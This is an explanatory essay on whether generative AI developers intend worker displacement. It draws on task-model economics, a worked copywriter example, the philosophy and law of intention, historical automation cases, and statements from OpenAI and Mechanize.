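# Is generative AI designed to displace workers? How to tell developers' intent from the effects of adoption

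## The dispute and the basic economics

Generative AI is software that produces text, computer code, images, sound or video on request. OpenAI's release of the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022 made it familiar, and people have argued about its effect on paid work ever since. Some writers, programmers and artists believe the companies behind the software designed it to replace them. Others attribute the losses to employers and clients who bought a general tool and used it to cut costs. Economists still disagree about how large the losses are.

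Suppose an advertising agency buys a writing tool, finds that it drafts passable copy, and stops hiring junior copywriters. The agency dismisses nobody, but a year later fewer junior copywriters have paid work than would otherwise have had it. It is not obvious who caused this or whether anyone intended it. The company that trained the underlying model has probably never heard of the agency. The agency's managers wanted lower costs and might have been just as happy to get them another way.

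Chatbots Behaving Badly's *Nobody Left to Catch the Logo* describes an anonymous agency owner who stopped hiring college graduates because AI now does much of the work they used to start on. The owner admitted that earlier juniors had grown into some of the firm's best people. This account is second-hand, but in Digiday's *‘Not hiring’ entry-level talent* (2026), executives concede much the same about their industry. At Catalyst, a London agency, one junior now runs five client accounts that once took a small team, with AI doing the research and first-pass copy, according to The News International's *AI is quietly wiping out entry-level jobs, experts warn* (2026). But employers in the same industry can choose differently. Entry-level roles make up 1% of vacancies in Australian digital advertising, according to AdNews' *Agencies react to 1% entry-level hiring* (2026), while the talent chief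 of the advertising group Publicis told AdNews that its hiring of coordinators had tripled in a year.

### Four answers

Some people answer that displacement is the purpose, and they can point to the stated goal of leading AI companies. OpenAI's charter sets artificial general intelligence (AGI) as the aim, and the company defines AGI as “highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work”. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026), in *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, quote that definition and remark that the ultimate aim of AGI would be to replace most of what workers do rather than give them new things to do. But a definition of what a machine can do is not yet a plan to replace workers, and the answer depends largely on what “designed to” means.

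Many people close to the losses blame employers instead. In *A Luddite’s Guide to the AI Economy* (Bateman and Merchant, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment podcast episode, Merchant, a journalist who has interviewed hundreds of workers whose jobs AI disrupted, describes a centuries-old power struggle in which bosses use new technology as leverage. Tepfenhart, who gave up freelance writing after twenty years, holds other people responsible in *AI Didn't Kill My Writing Jobs. People Did* (2026). *The Mirage of “Pro-Worker AI” via Public Policy* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, also attributes job effects to millions of separate decisions by businesses, but treats this as a reason to leave the technology alone.

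The economists Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson argue that incentives push developers toward automation, whether or not developers want anyone out of work. An employer may prefer a tool that automates because it cuts costs, but also because it weakens a union's bargaining position or makes well-paid specialists easier to replace. Developers build what such customers will buy, and their existing business models and a research culture that treats AGI as the highest goal push them in the same direction. *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (2026) states the general principle that incentives shape the direction of technical change. The argument is weakest in its evidence, since Acemoglu and colleagues acknowledge that they base their claim that the market neglects alternatives to automation tools on anecdote and an informal assessment.

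Nobody has yet shown that AI has had a large effect on employment. In *What is really happening to jobs?*, a brief from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR), Mahoney, McEntarfer and Wahal judge that AI's current effect on total employment is probably small, though it may account for part of the hard job market facing new graduates. A review from Brookings, a Washington think tank, calls the evidence inconclusive. It also gives a reason to distrust what companies report, which is that chief executives can take more pride in attributing a hiring freeze to AI than in admitting they hired too many people after the pandemic.

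That warning applies to surveys like the one behind The Open University's *Harnessing young talent pipelines in a digital world* (2026), which covered 1,500 leaders of UK organisations. According to Raconteur's *The UK's missing link*, 19% of employers had cut early-career recruitment, and 42% of those linked the cut to AI taking on entry-level tasks. That is about 8% of all the employers, and some of them may have had other reasons. Work Foundation's *First steps*, a study of youth employment in Britain, also cautions against attributing weak hiring to AI alone.

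### From the developer to the labour market

An AI writing tool runs on a large language model. The model's developer trains it on a very large body of text to predict which fragment comes next, and then trains it further to follow instructions. Nobody programs it specifically to write slogans, and the same model can also summarise a contract or repair code. Earlier office software followed rules that a programmer had spelled out, which suited it to routine tasks and little else.

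Economists built a theory on that limit. As *Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement* (2026) recounts, Autor, Levy and Murnane sorted tasks into routine and non-routine, cognitive and manual, and argued that automation replaces people in routine tasks while making them more productive in the others. Drafting an advertisement counted as non-routine, so the theory predicted that automation would help the people who did it. Generative AI has changed which tasks are open to replacement, because it most affects language-intensive, analytical and creative tasks, which *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) describes as central to many white-collar occupations.

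Several decisions come between an AI model and a lost job. A developer, meaning a company that trains a generative model or builds a product on one, decides what to build. Often one developer trains the model and another pays to use it in a product such as a writing tool. An adopter (an employer, client or individual who uses the product) then decides whether to give the tool to its copywriters or replace some of them with it. Any effect on the labour market comes after that, perhaps as fewer vacancies or lower fees, and it may not be measurable. *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (2026) places the firm's decision between what the technology could do and what happens to aggregate employment. What adopters pay for also affects what developers build next.

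Acemoglu and colleagues give an example of how much the employer who adopts a technology can matter. Empowerment Companion is an AI assistant that guides custodial workers through their tasks at an enterprise that employs people with disabilities. Amazon Flex is an app through which Amazon hires, monitors and dismisses delivery drivers. They guess that the two differ little as technology and attribute the difference to intention, since one supports workers' autonomy and the other apparently enforces central control. But they concede that employers might eventually find Empowerment Companion more profitable if they used it like Flex. If so, a design meant to help workers protects them only as long as the employer uses it that way.

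### Jobs as bundles of tasks

Most economists use some version of the task model to work out how a tool affects the number of jobs. In *Automation and New Tasks*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019) treat production as a range of tasks, each performed by either people or machines. A job is a bundle of these tasks. The tasks lie on a line from N − 1 to N, ordered so that people's advantage over machines is greatest at the right-hand end. Machines do everything up to some point I, and people do the rest. Automation moves I to the right, so people lose tasks. New tasks move N to the right, so people gain some, while the oldest tasks drop off the left end. In the simplest version of the model, labour's share of income equals N − I, the length of the stretch that people still cover.

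Total wages equal the value of output multiplied by labour's share of it. Automation lowers that share, but it also lowers costs, which lets firms sell more, so total wages can rise or fall. Acemoglu and Restrepo show that new tasks, by contrast, always raise both labour's share and the demand for labour. When they applied their model to industry data, they attributed the slower growth of employment over the preceding three decades to faster automation (especially in manufacturing), weaker creation of new tasks and slower productivity growth.

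New tasks have historically been an important source of jobs. Acemoglu and colleagues cite an estimate that more than six in ten American workers in 2018 had occupational specialties that did not exist in 1940. But new work can be poor work. Amazon created over 1.5 million jobs between 2000 and 2024, most of them in warehouses and delivery, where pay was low because many people had the skills. For some copywriters, the new task is editing machine drafts. Willison (2025), in *Copywriters reveal how AI has decimated their industry*, passes on accounts that Merchant collected from twelve copywriters, one of whom went from a career with prospects to being “relegated to someone who edits AI”.

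Substitution occurs when a tool does a task that a person was previously paid to do. A complement is a tool that makes a person's work more valuable or productive without taking it over. One product can replace the junior employee who wrote first drafts and complement the senior employee who chooses among them. Exposure is the share of an occupation's tasks that a model could do or speed up. High exposure does not mean that jobs have been lost, or even that workers use AI. Brookings notes that several clerical occupations rank high on exposure but low on actual use of AI.

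Displacement here means a fall in paid work for people in an occupation because a tool does their tasks, whether through layoffs, fewer hires or fewer commissions. Economists who use the task model use the term "displacement effect" more narrowly, for the loss of tasks to machines before counting any rise in demand or any new tasks. An occupation can lose tasks in this way and still have as much paid work as before.

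### Ten copywriters

Suppose the agency employs ten copywriters, each of whom spends 40% of the time drafting and 60% on other tasks, such as talking to clients and editing. If a tool takes over all the drafting, six people can produce what ten produced before. To keep all ten employed, the agency must sell 10/6 as much copy as it used to, an increase of two thirds. More generally, if a tool takes over a share s of the work, output must grow by s/(1 − s) to keep employment level.

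Output has to grow by about 11% when s is 10%, but to ten times its old level when s is 90%. May Habib heads Writer, a company that sells a generative AI platform to large firms. According to This Week in Fintech's *Live from HumanX*, she expects the work that enterprises do to need 10% of current headcount eventually, and she expects firms to use the freed capacity to take market share or build new products. Writer's own website quotes her as calling layoffs “not a viable AI strategy”. Both statements can hold only if customers find an enormous amount of extra work for people to do. Taking market share also means taking business from other firms, so an agency that keeps its ten copywriters by winning a rival's clients moves the displacement to the rival.

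Employment in the occupation as a whole therefore depends on total demand, a point for which *The Agentic Economy* (2026) cites the economist James Bessen. If copywriters' time is the agency's only cost, the tool is free, and the agency passes the whole saving on to clients, the price of copy falls by 40%. How much more copy clients then buy depends on the price elasticity of demand, roughly the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1%. With a constant elasticity e, the number of copywriters needed changes from 10 to 10 × 0.6^(1 − e).

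| Elasticity of demand | Output (100 before the tool) | Copywriters needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 6 |
| 0.5 | 129 | 7.7 |
| 1 | 167 | 10 |
| 1.5 | 215 | 12.9 |

Employment holds steady at an elasticity of exactly one, where clients spend the same total on copy as before and get more of it. The agency hires if cheaper copy leads clients to spend more in total, and shrinks if they spend less. The tool is the same in every row of the table, which is why *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* warns against inferring the net effect on employment from a machine's productivity alone.

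The number of jobs also depends on the adopter's choices. If the agency keeps half the saving as profit, the price falls by only 20%, and at an elasticity of one it needs 7.5 copywriters instead of ten. Checking the tool's drafts, by contrast, adds work. If checking takes a quarter of the time the tool saves, producing the old output takes seven people, and sales must rise by 43% rather than 67% to keep everyone.

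Headcount also doesn't show what workers are paid or who bears the loss of jobs. Acemoglu and colleagues imagine a tool that lets anyone with basic mechanical skill maintain an aircraft. They conclude that mechanics' wages would fall even if airlines hired more of them, because their expertise would no longer be scarce. Job losses can also fall on people outside the firm. If an agency with ten copywriters loses two each year and replaces none, it has six after two years without a single layoff, and the people who lose out are applicants it never interviewed.

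### Why the answer matters

A legislator who wants to prevent such losses has to know whether to act on developers or employers. If developers aim at displacement, or cannot profit without it, rules about what they build and sell are a natural response. If employers choose it freely, labour law and collective bargaining address the cause more directly. Hollywood's screenwriters used collective bargaining in 2023, when they struck against the studios that hire them rather than the companies that train models. Acemoglu and colleagues point out that the same profession had welcomed word processors, which saved writers time without making their skill at crafting stories less valuable.

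If incentives are to blame, policy has several possible targets. Acemoglu and colleagues list nine directions, including tax reform, antitrust enforcement, a stronger voice for workers and protection against the theft of their expertise. The economist Joshua Gans objects to the whole approach. In *WTF is pro-worker AI*, he argues that nobody can reliably predict a tool's effect on workers from its design. An AI teaching assistant might make teachers more effective, or it might let more people compete for their jobs. He also asks what the market fails to price, as it fails to price pollution. His point about prediction is strong, and the copywriter arithmetic supports it. He is less persuasive on market failure, because Acemoglu and colleagues do name a candidate. Firms may automate to capture the extra pay that specialised workers command, even where doing so lowers total productivity.

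If AI has not had large effects on hiring, a rule aimed at AI could miss whatever is holding hiring down, such as high interest rates.

Blame is also hard to assign because it depends on what people meant to do as well as what they caused. A developer that wants copywriters to lose their jobs and one that only expects some of them to could sell the agency the same tool at the same price.

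## Decide what "designed to displace" means

Those two developers differ in the part that lost jobs play in their plans. In *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation*, the eighteenth-century philosopher Jeremy Bentham developed a vocabulary for such differences, using the death of King William II of England, whom Sir Walter Tyrrel shot while hunting stags. Bentham imagined several versions of what Tyrrel had in mind. In one, he kills the king out of hatred, and in another, to rob the body. In a third, he aims at a stag, sees that he is as likely to hit the king, and shoots anyway. In a fourth, the king's death never crosses his mind.

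Each version matches something people mean when they call generative AI "designed to displace". The developer may want displacement for its own sake. Displacement may be a means of making money, because customers pay for the product out of the wages they save. It may be a side effect that the developer foresees but does not need. Or the developer may neither intend nor foresee it. Products that replace labour may also win customers and funding whatever their developers intend, so that the market selects them. This last claim has no counterpart in Bentham, because it is not about anyone's state of mind.

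| Claim | Evidence that would support it | Evidence that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Displacement is the aim | The developer gives up profit in order to see people replaced | The developer is just as content to sell a version that replaces nobody |
| Displacement is the means | Prices, sales pitches and revenue forecasts depend on customers paying fewer people | Customers who keep all their staff pay as much and renew as often |
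| Displacement is a foreseen side effect | The developer predicts job losses, but its revenue does not depend on them | The developer never considered the matter, or its revenue needs the losses |
| Displacement is neither intended nor foreseen | Records from the time show that staff expected no losses | Someone inside the company warned of losses before the launch |
| The market selects labour-replacing products | Such products outsell others, even when their developers set out to help workers | Products that help workers without replacing them attract as much custom and funding |

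A memo that predicts job losses shows only that someone foresaw them. It is equally consistent with displacement being the aim, the means or a side effect. Selection by the market is compatible with every row above it, and a developer may also have two motives at once, as Bentham allowed.

### Intention, foresight and blame

In Bentham's terms, a consequence is directly intentional if the prospect of it helped motivate the person to act, and obliquely intentional if the person thought it likely but the prospect of it played no part. He divided direct intention into ultimate and mediate. Tyrrel intends the king's death ultimately if he acts from hatred, since the prospect of the death is enough to move him, but only mediately if he wants the king dead in order to rob him. Aims and means are therefore both directly intended, while side effects are not.

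Section 2.02 of the *Model Penal Code*, a template for American state legislatures, draws a similar line between purpose and knowledge. A person acts purposely if it is their “conscious object” to cause a result, and knowingly if they are aware that the result is “practically certain” to follow. The Code's definitions list “designed” as an equivalent of “purposely”. Only this vocabulary carries over, since selling a writing tool is not a crime, but it implies that a developer does not design its product to cause job losses merely by being practically certain that they will follow.

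Bentham and the Code differ on consequences that are merely likely. Tyrrel thought he was as likely to hit the king as the stag, and Bentham counted the death as obliquely intentional. Under the Code, an even chance falls well short of practical certainty, so Tyrrel would at most be reckless, meaning that he consciously disregarded a substantial and unjustifiable risk. This matters for AI because a developer that expects some displacement may be unsure how much, or in which occupations. People who should have been aware of such a risk but were not are negligent under the Code, so even if a developer foresaw no displacement, we still have to ask whether it should have.

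People do not keep to these distinctions in ordinary speech. Knobe (2003), in *Intentional Action and Side-Effects in Ordinary Language*, gave 78 people in a Manhattan park a story about a company chairman who approves a profitable programme and does not care at all how it affects the environment. When the programme harmed the environment, 82% said the chairman had harmed it intentionally. When it helped, 77% said he had not helped it intentionally, although his attitude was the same in both stories. A second experiment, about a lieutenant and his soldiers, produced the same pattern. Knobe suggests that blame may explain the pattern, since people blamed the men heavily for bad side effects and gave them little praise for good ones. If the same is true of job losses, two people could agree on every fact about a developer's plans and still disagree about whether the developer destroyed jobs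 intentionally, because one of them regards the loss as worse.

The legal philosopher Duff, in *Intention, Agency and Criminal Liability*, separates what a person intends from what a person brings about intentionally. People intend only what they act in order to achieve, but they also bring about intentionally any expected harm that gave them a reason not to act, because others can fairly ask them to justify it. People can disagree about which harms these are, since they disagree about what a person is responsible for. An examiner who fails a bad thesis, knowing that this will end the student's career, may reply that careers are not an examiner's concern. A gunsmith who sells to a customer he knows is planning a crime cannot make the same reply in court, even if he wants only the profit. A developer that says staffing is up to its customers is making the examiner's reply. Layoffs are legal,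 so the gunsmith is a harsh comparison, but whether to accept the developer's reply is a moral judgement about its responsibilities rather than a finding about its plans.

On Duff's account, a developer can displace workers intentionally without designing anything to displace them. It makes sense to reserve "designed to displace" for cases where displacement is the developer's aim or a means to it.

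### Double effect and the problem of closeness

Moral philosophers have often treated the difference between a means and a side effect as important. Thomas Aquinas argued that a person may kill an attacker in self-defence if his intention is to save his own life. Philosophers and theologians developed this into the doctrine of double effect, under which it can be permissible to cause a harm as a side effect when causing the same harm as a means would be wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* illustrates it with one bomber who kills civilians to weaken the enemy's resolve and another who attacks a military target knowing that the same number of civilians will die. Under the doctrine, only the second attack may be permissible.

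The traditional doctrine of double effect permits a foreseen harm only if the act is good or neutral in itself, the agent intends only the good effect, the harm does not produce the good effect, and there is a proportionately serious reason to allow the harm. Plausible versions add that the agent must try to keep the harm small. A developer that says “we only foresaw the job losses” has met at most part of this standard. It must still show what benefit justified the losses and what it did to limit them. Intending harm as a means can also be permissible, as when a surgeon amputates a limb to save a life.

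The doctrine of double effect has a well-known weakness, which philosophers call the problem of closeness. Fischer, Ravizza and Copp (1993), in *Quinn on Double Effect*, quote Philippa Foot's story of cavers trapped by rising floodwater behind a fat man stuck in the exit. Suppose they use a stick of dynamite and plead that they never wanted to kill him, only to blow him into small pieces. Foot found this ridiculous, but admitted that it is hard to explain where the line falls between what people aim at and what is merely very close to it. Jonathan Bennett made the problem harder by pointing out that a bomber who wants to demoralise the enemy needs the civilians only to seem dead until the war ends. Alexander Pruss replies in *Plans and their Accomplishment* that the bomber does intend their deaths, because killing them is the bomber's chosen way of making them seem dead. Pruss concedes that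 this reply will not deal with more elaborate cases.

Warren Quinn tried to avoid relying on closeness by asking whether the agent deliberately involves the victims in something in order to gain from their involvement, and whether that involvement harms them. By this test, writers whose texts a developer used to train its model arguably have a stronger complaint than receptionists, whose work it did not use. But Fischer and colleagues found a case that fits Quinn's definition and is plainly not the kind he meant to capture. Jack wants to ask Mary out in the library, so he lures Sam away with an invented story about music at a coffeehouse, and a drunk driver kills Sam on the way there. In *What have I done?*, Chappell would settle such cases by our shared understanding of what counts as doing a given action, not by any theory of closeness. No proposal has won general acceptance.

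Like the cavers, a developer might insist that it never wanted anyone to lose work and only wanted customers to spend less on wages. How convincing this is depends on which loss is meant. If an advertising agency cuts its copywriting payroll, copywriters receive less money from that agency, and it is hard to see the saving and the loss as two events. A fall in the total number of paid copywriters is a more distant result, because cheaper copy may bring in enough new orders for other agencies to hire. A developer could therefore need its customers to cut their payrolls while only foreseeing, or even doubting, that the occupation as a whole will shrink.

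### The failure test

Duff offers a test that is easier to apply to a product. An intended effect is part of a person's reason for acting, so the action at least partly fails if the effect doesn't occur. His example is Barrett, who set off a bomb against a prison wall to free his Fenian friends and killed twelve people living nearby. Barrett would have thought his plan a failure if the wall had stood, but not if everyone had survived.

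The test for AI is whether the developer would count the product as a failure if it did its task but no employer saved any labour.

It is essential to suppose that the tool works. In another of Duff's examples, a man crosses a snow-covered lawn without meaning to mark the snow. If there were no marks, we could infer that he had never crossed and that his plan had failed, even though leaving marks was no part of his plan. Similarly, there might be no job losses only because a tool didn't work, and we could infer nothing from that about its developer's intent.

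An imaginary code-completion assistant suggests the next few lines as a programmer types, and its developer charges customers a monthly fee for each programmer who uses it. Suppose customers finish features sooner, ship more software and keep all their programmers. They are satisfied, and the developer would lose revenue if they employed fewer programmers, so displacement is neither its aim nor its means. But "saved any labour" is ambiguous, because it could refer to hours on each task or to work in total. If every feature took as many hours as before, customers would wonder what they were paying for, and the developer would have failed. Many tools are worth buying because they save hours on a task. The relevant question for displacement is whether the developer needs customers to pay for less work in total.

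A hypothetical "AI employee" costs $1,000 a month, and its sales page compares that fee with a $4,000 monthly salary. If customers kept paying everyone they would otherwise have paid, they would spend an extra $1,000 a month instead of saving $3,000. Some might find the additional output worth the fee, but many would cancel, and the developer would probably consider the product a failure. Displacement therefore looks like the means by which the product succeeds. But a two-person firm that could never have afforded a copywriter might buy the product and displace nobody. A developer with enough customers like that would do very well, so the label "AI employee" doesn't settle whether the product is designed to displace workers.

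The test gives no clear answer when a developer doesn't mind whether customers use the hours they save to cut staff or to produce more, which may be true of many developers. Bentham called this disjunctive intention, where a person intends one outcome or the other without preferring either. If all the customers chose to produce more, the product would not have failed, so on a strict reading the developer did not intend displacement. But displacement was one of the two outcomes that sales relied on, so calling it a mere side effect seems too generous.

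Success also depends on how much revenue a company needs. A small company might do well if its customers kept all their staff, but the same outcome might ruin a company that has raised billions in the expectation of capturing part of the wage bill. Under the failure test, that company's business would fail even though its product succeeded.

### A foundry and a tomato field

Two older cases from Winner's (1980) *Do Artifacts Have Politics?*, an essay on how machines and structures can embody power, show what the test picks out. In the mid-1880s Cyrus McCormick II, who ran a factory in Chicago that made reaping machines, added new and largely untested pneumatic moulding machines to its foundry at an estimated cost of $500,000. He was fighting the National Union of Iron Molders. Winner, who relies on the historian Robert Ozanne, reports that McCormick saw the machines as a way to “weed out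 the bad element among the men”, meaning the skilled workers who had organised the union's local branch. Unskilled workers ran the machines, which made worse castings at a higher cost than the old process. McCormick abandoned them after three years, by which time the union was broken.

The machines failed as foundry equipment but succeeded in breaking the union, so the failure test clearly indicates that breaking the union was McCormick's aim. Replacing the skilled moulders was his means of doing it. But McCormick was an adopter who bought the machines, and nothing in Winner's account suggests that whoever designed them cared about the union. The case is good evidence that an employer can adopt a technology to displace particular people, but it is not evidence about developers.

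The poor castings prove little about McCormick's motive, since an owner who wants only efficiency can also buy an untested machine that works badly. The main evidence of motive is McCormick's own words. There was certainly a bitter dispute in the moulding department. *Victory in the McCormicks Strike*, which Albert Parsons published in the Chicago labour paper The Alarm in April 1885, quotes a member of the strike committee who named “persecution” as the main cause there. But this was a striker talking to a sympathetic reporter, and the quotation does not show why McCormick bought the machines. Messer-Kruse (2011), in *Strike or anarchist plot?*, re-examined the 1886 riot at the plant and found working relations there more complicated than the usual account allows.

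Critics have cast more doubt on Winner's best-known example. He wrote that Robert Moses, who built New York's parkways, kept the bridges over them low so that buses could not carry poor and black people to the beach. Joerges (1999), in *Do Politics have Artefacts*, concluded that the story “turns out to be counterfactual”. The sociologist Bruno Latour, in Domus' *Bruno Latour* (2022), accepts that Moses openly meant to keep trucks off the parkways but dismisses the racial reading as ideology. These objections concern the bridges, not the foundry, but they show how easily a good story about a designer's intentions can go beyond what the records support.

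From the late 1940s, researchers at the University of California developed a tomato harvester that cuts the plants, shakes the fruit loose and, in later models, sorts it electronically. It saved growers roughly five to seven dollars a ton compared with picking by hand, but it cost more than $50,000, which only large growers could justify. The number of tomato growers fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, while output rose. By the late 1970s, mechanisation had eliminated an estimated 32,000 jobs. Winner knew of nobody who thought the harvester was the result of a plot. William Friedland and Amy Barton, who had studied the dispute, explicitly said its developers did not want to concentrate the industry in fewer hands.

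The absence of a plot rules out displacement as an aim, but not as a means. The harvester's developers could have needed to replace pickers without wanting to drive out small growers. If the machine had gathered the tomatoes but still left growers needing as many people in the fields, few growers would have spent $50,000 on it, and its developers could hardly have called it a success. Saving labour was very probably the means, even though nobody wished the pickers any harm.

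Winner thought that asking who intended the harm was the wrong approach here. Agricultural research at American land-grant universities had favoured large agribusiness for decades, so that, in his words, “the technological deck has been stacked long in advance”. This is close to the claim that the market selects products that replace labour, except that public universities did much of the selecting. Winner's claim is also harder to refute than one about intentions. Testing it would require comparing the machines that researchers developed with the ones they passed over, and finding out why.

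### What a general-purpose tool is for

"Designed to" can also refer to a thing's function. On one common account, an artifact's function is the use its designer plans for. A chair is for sitting on, even if its owner props a door open with it. By that standard, McCormick's machines were for casting iron, whatever his reasons for buying them, and the harvester was for harvesting tomatoes with fewer workers. Winner objected to judging technology only by its uses, because a design can serve purposes beyond its immediate use. He also pointed out that choices remain after the decision to build. For example, adding electronic sorters to the harvester changed its effect on the balance of wealth and power in California agriculture. The historian David Noble compared two kinds of automated machine tool with similar components and found that choosing one over the other had crucial consequences for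 struggles between managers and workers on the shop floor.

The account works best for things with one obvious job, which a language model doesn't have. Its developer plans for it to follow whatever instructions people give it, within limits, and that plan covers both a copywriter who wants a second opinion and a manager who wants to replace one. A minimal description of the model's function, such as "produces text on request", leaves displacement out, while a broad one includes every possible use, so neither is much help. The problem is smaller for a product that another company builds on the model, such as an assistant inside a programmer's editor or an agent with a job title, because that company has planned a particular use. It usually makes more sense to ask what a product is for than what a model is for, and the two questions may concern the intentions of different companies.

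A general-purpose system can still be designed to displace workers. A company can plan for a system to do nearly any paid task, as OpenAI's definition of AGI suggests, without a view on which employers will use it to cut staff.

The way people use a design also changes over time. Architects in Haussmann's Paris put back stairs in apartment buildings to keep servants apart from the families they served. Students ended up using the stairs, which the architects never anticipated, and Latour concludes that it is always difficult to infer a designer's intention from a design. Similarly, an assistant built to help junior programmers could become a reason not to hire any.

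### Whose intent counts in a company

The people in a company can have different aims, although the discussion so far has treated "the developer" as having a single mind. A founder may want a world without work, the engineers may want to spare programmers some drudgery, and an investor may want only a return. Lawyers are used to treating a company as one agent, and the *Model Penal Code* defines "person" to include a corporation where relevant. But this definition does not settle whose conscious object counts as the corporation's, and people who argue about AI companies tend to pick whichever person's aim suits their case.

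One reasonable rule is to ask who can change, fund or cancel the product, and what would make them do it. Suppose engineers build an assistant that programmers love, but executives cancel it because customers have not reduced headcount. Displacement was the company's means, whatever the engineers hoped. Now suppose a founder gives speeches about replacing all human labour, while the company sells, prices and improves a tool that works only when a skilled person operates it. The speeches are evidence of the founder's aim, but only weak evidence about the product. They are stronger evidence if the founder controls the board and can later turn the company towards that aim.

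Investors rarely design anything, but their aims matter to the extent that they shape what the company builds. Founders who would rather help workers may find that they can raise money only by promising to replace them. Duff's example of a traveller helps to judge their intent. A man desperate to leave London boards a plane to Manchester, a place he dislikes. If he chose that flight because Manchester was his best escape route, he intends to go there despite disliking it. Likewise, founders who accept money on condition that their product replaces workers intend to replace them, even if they regret it. If the man simply took the first plane out and would have been as happy to land at Luton, he does not intend to go to Manchester, although he knows the plane is going there. Founders are in this second position if their investors would have been just as pleased with a product that made workers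 more valuable.

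## Read what developers say they are trying to do

Outsiders can't easily tell whether founders needed AI to displace workers or only expected it to, so people usually start with what the founders have said. AI companies publish mission statements, give interviews, pitch to investors and file documents with regulators, and the same company can sound quite different in each.

### How to weigh a statement

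If someone at an AI company says, "Within five years, our software will do most entry-level office work," the statement's value as evidence of intent depends partly on who said it. A sales manager may be repeating a slogan, whereas a founder who controls the company can act on the idea. Founders' control varies. Elon Musk holds about 85% of the votes at SpaceX, the rocket company that also owns the AI developer xAI, according to the financial newsletter Cape Fear Advisors in *SpaceX's $28,500,000,000,000 TAM*. At Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, a trust elects most of the board, while a special share gives the co-founders 50.1% of the votes on most other matters, under the terms in the company's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026) concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders will largely run the company anyway.

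The audience for a statement also matters. Lawyers give extra weight to statements against the speaker's own interest, on the theory that people seldom invent things that hurt them. A founder who tells legislators that the product will put clerks out of work seems to be making such a statement, because it invites regulation. The same remark to investors may be a sales pitch rather than an admission, because it implies that the product is worth a great deal of money.

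The sentence about office work is a forecast, which is what the speaker expects, rather than an aim, which is what the speaker is trying to bring about. Unlike someone predicting the weather, though, a developer can influence the outcome by slowing down, changing the product or declining to sell it. If it forecasts job losses and carries on, that is good evidence that it foresaw them, but it would be a mistake to read the forecast as a plan.

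A securities filing is a better source than an interview for facts about a company's business, because the company is more exposed to lawsuits if the filing is false. When an American company first sells shares to the public, section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 lets buyers sue over an untrue statement of material fact in the registration statement, or an omission that made it misleading, without showing that the company meant to deceive them. Investors can also sue over what an executive says in an interview, but for securities fraud they generally have to prove intent or recklessness, and courts often dismiss complaints about vague optimism.

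A filing is a less reliable guide to the future. Companies tend to introduce their largest claims about the future with "we believe". In *Omnicare* (2015), the US Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion is not an untrue statement of fact just because it turns out to be wrong, although it can mislead investors if the company does not disclose how weak its basis was.

### OpenAI's Charter and its 2026 plan

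OpenAI's 2018 Charter states the company's mission, which is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. It defines AGI as systems better than people at most paid work, and says OpenAI will try to build it. Because this aim comes from the company itself, it deserves more weight than a remark in an interview. But the Charter does not mention jobs or wages. In it, OpenAI promises to avoid uses of AI that harm humanity or “unduly concentrate power”. It also promises to stop competing with any safety-conscious project that comes close to AGI first, and to help that project instead. A company that mainly wanted to collect the money now spent on wages would be unlikely to offer to help a rival do so, although OpenAI does not have to act on this promise until such a rival appears.

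A machine that outperforms people at a task does not necessarily replace them. If computing power is scarce, firms may do best to use it where the machine's advantage is greatest and pay people to do the rest, even if the machine would be better at that too. Still, OpenAI chose to define AGI by paid work when it could have used scientific discoveries or test scores, so it can hardly claim later that job losses were a surprise.

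The tone had changed by June 2026. In *Built for broad benefit*, OpenAI's chief executive and chief scientist write that “Entirely automating everything is not the future we want” (Altman and Pachocki, 2026). They call such a future unfulfilling and dangerous, and expect a key long-term role for people to be “deciding what is worth doing”.

This rules out very little, though it sounds reassuring. A company could automate 90% of paid work without entirely automating everything. By the same arithmetic as in the example of the ten copywriters, employment would then hold steady only if output grew tenfold. Deciding what is worth doing might occupy most adults or only a few thousand executives. Altman and Pachocki do not say which they expect, or whether anyone would be paid for it. They want the gains from AI to be widely shared, but people can receive a share without having jobs.

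The clearest target for automation in the plan is the work of OpenAI's own staff. Altman and Pachocki say the company's three main goals are to build an automated AI researcher, to accelerate the economy, and to give everyone on Earth a personal AGI. They say the company believes that AI systems may do a significant fraction of its research by March 2028, though working "in tandem" with its own researchers.

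The 2026 plan does not replace the Charter's definition of AGI, and the two documents are compatible, because OpenAI can try to build a machine that outperforms people at most paid work while hoping that society will not use it for all of that work. In arguing for international coordination on safety, Altman and Pachocki also write that the incentives created by commercial and national competition are “hard to escape”. The remark applies to labour as well, and it suggests that the wishes of OpenAI's leaders may not determine what the company does.

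Readers sometimes dismiss a boast about automation as marketing but take a reassurance about jobs at face value. The reassurance also has an audience, because workers, voters and legislators all have reasons to want to hear that AI will leave people with something to do. It would be stronger evidence if OpenAI gave something up to act on it, for example by turning away customers who planned to use its models to cut staff.

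### Mechanize

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) stated their aim explicitly when they announced their startup, Mechanize. It would produce virtual work environments, benchmarks and training data to enable “the full automation of the economy”. The environments would simulate the work people do, including long tasks with no clear criteria for success, so that AI agents could learn to do it. The founders called the potential market “absurdly large” and measured it by wages, which they put at around $18 trillion a year in the United States and $60 trillion worldwide.

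They want this because they think it would create abundance. They expect that completely automating labour would probably cause explosive economic growth, which could bring much higher living standards and goods that nobody can yet imagine, and they want to realise this potential “as soon as possible”. In Bentham's terms, abundance is the ultimate object and automation is the means to it. They also expect the business to make money by replacing paid labour. Under the failure test, Mechanize would have failed by its founders' own standard if its products worked and sold well but people still did most of the world's paid work.

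Mechanize's announcement is about as direct as evidence of intent can be without access to internal records. The founders were describing their own company's purpose, and their description exposed them to public hostility that a blander one would have avoided. They may still have exaggerated, because the announcement was addressed to potential investors, employees and customers, and extreme ambition can appeal to all of them.

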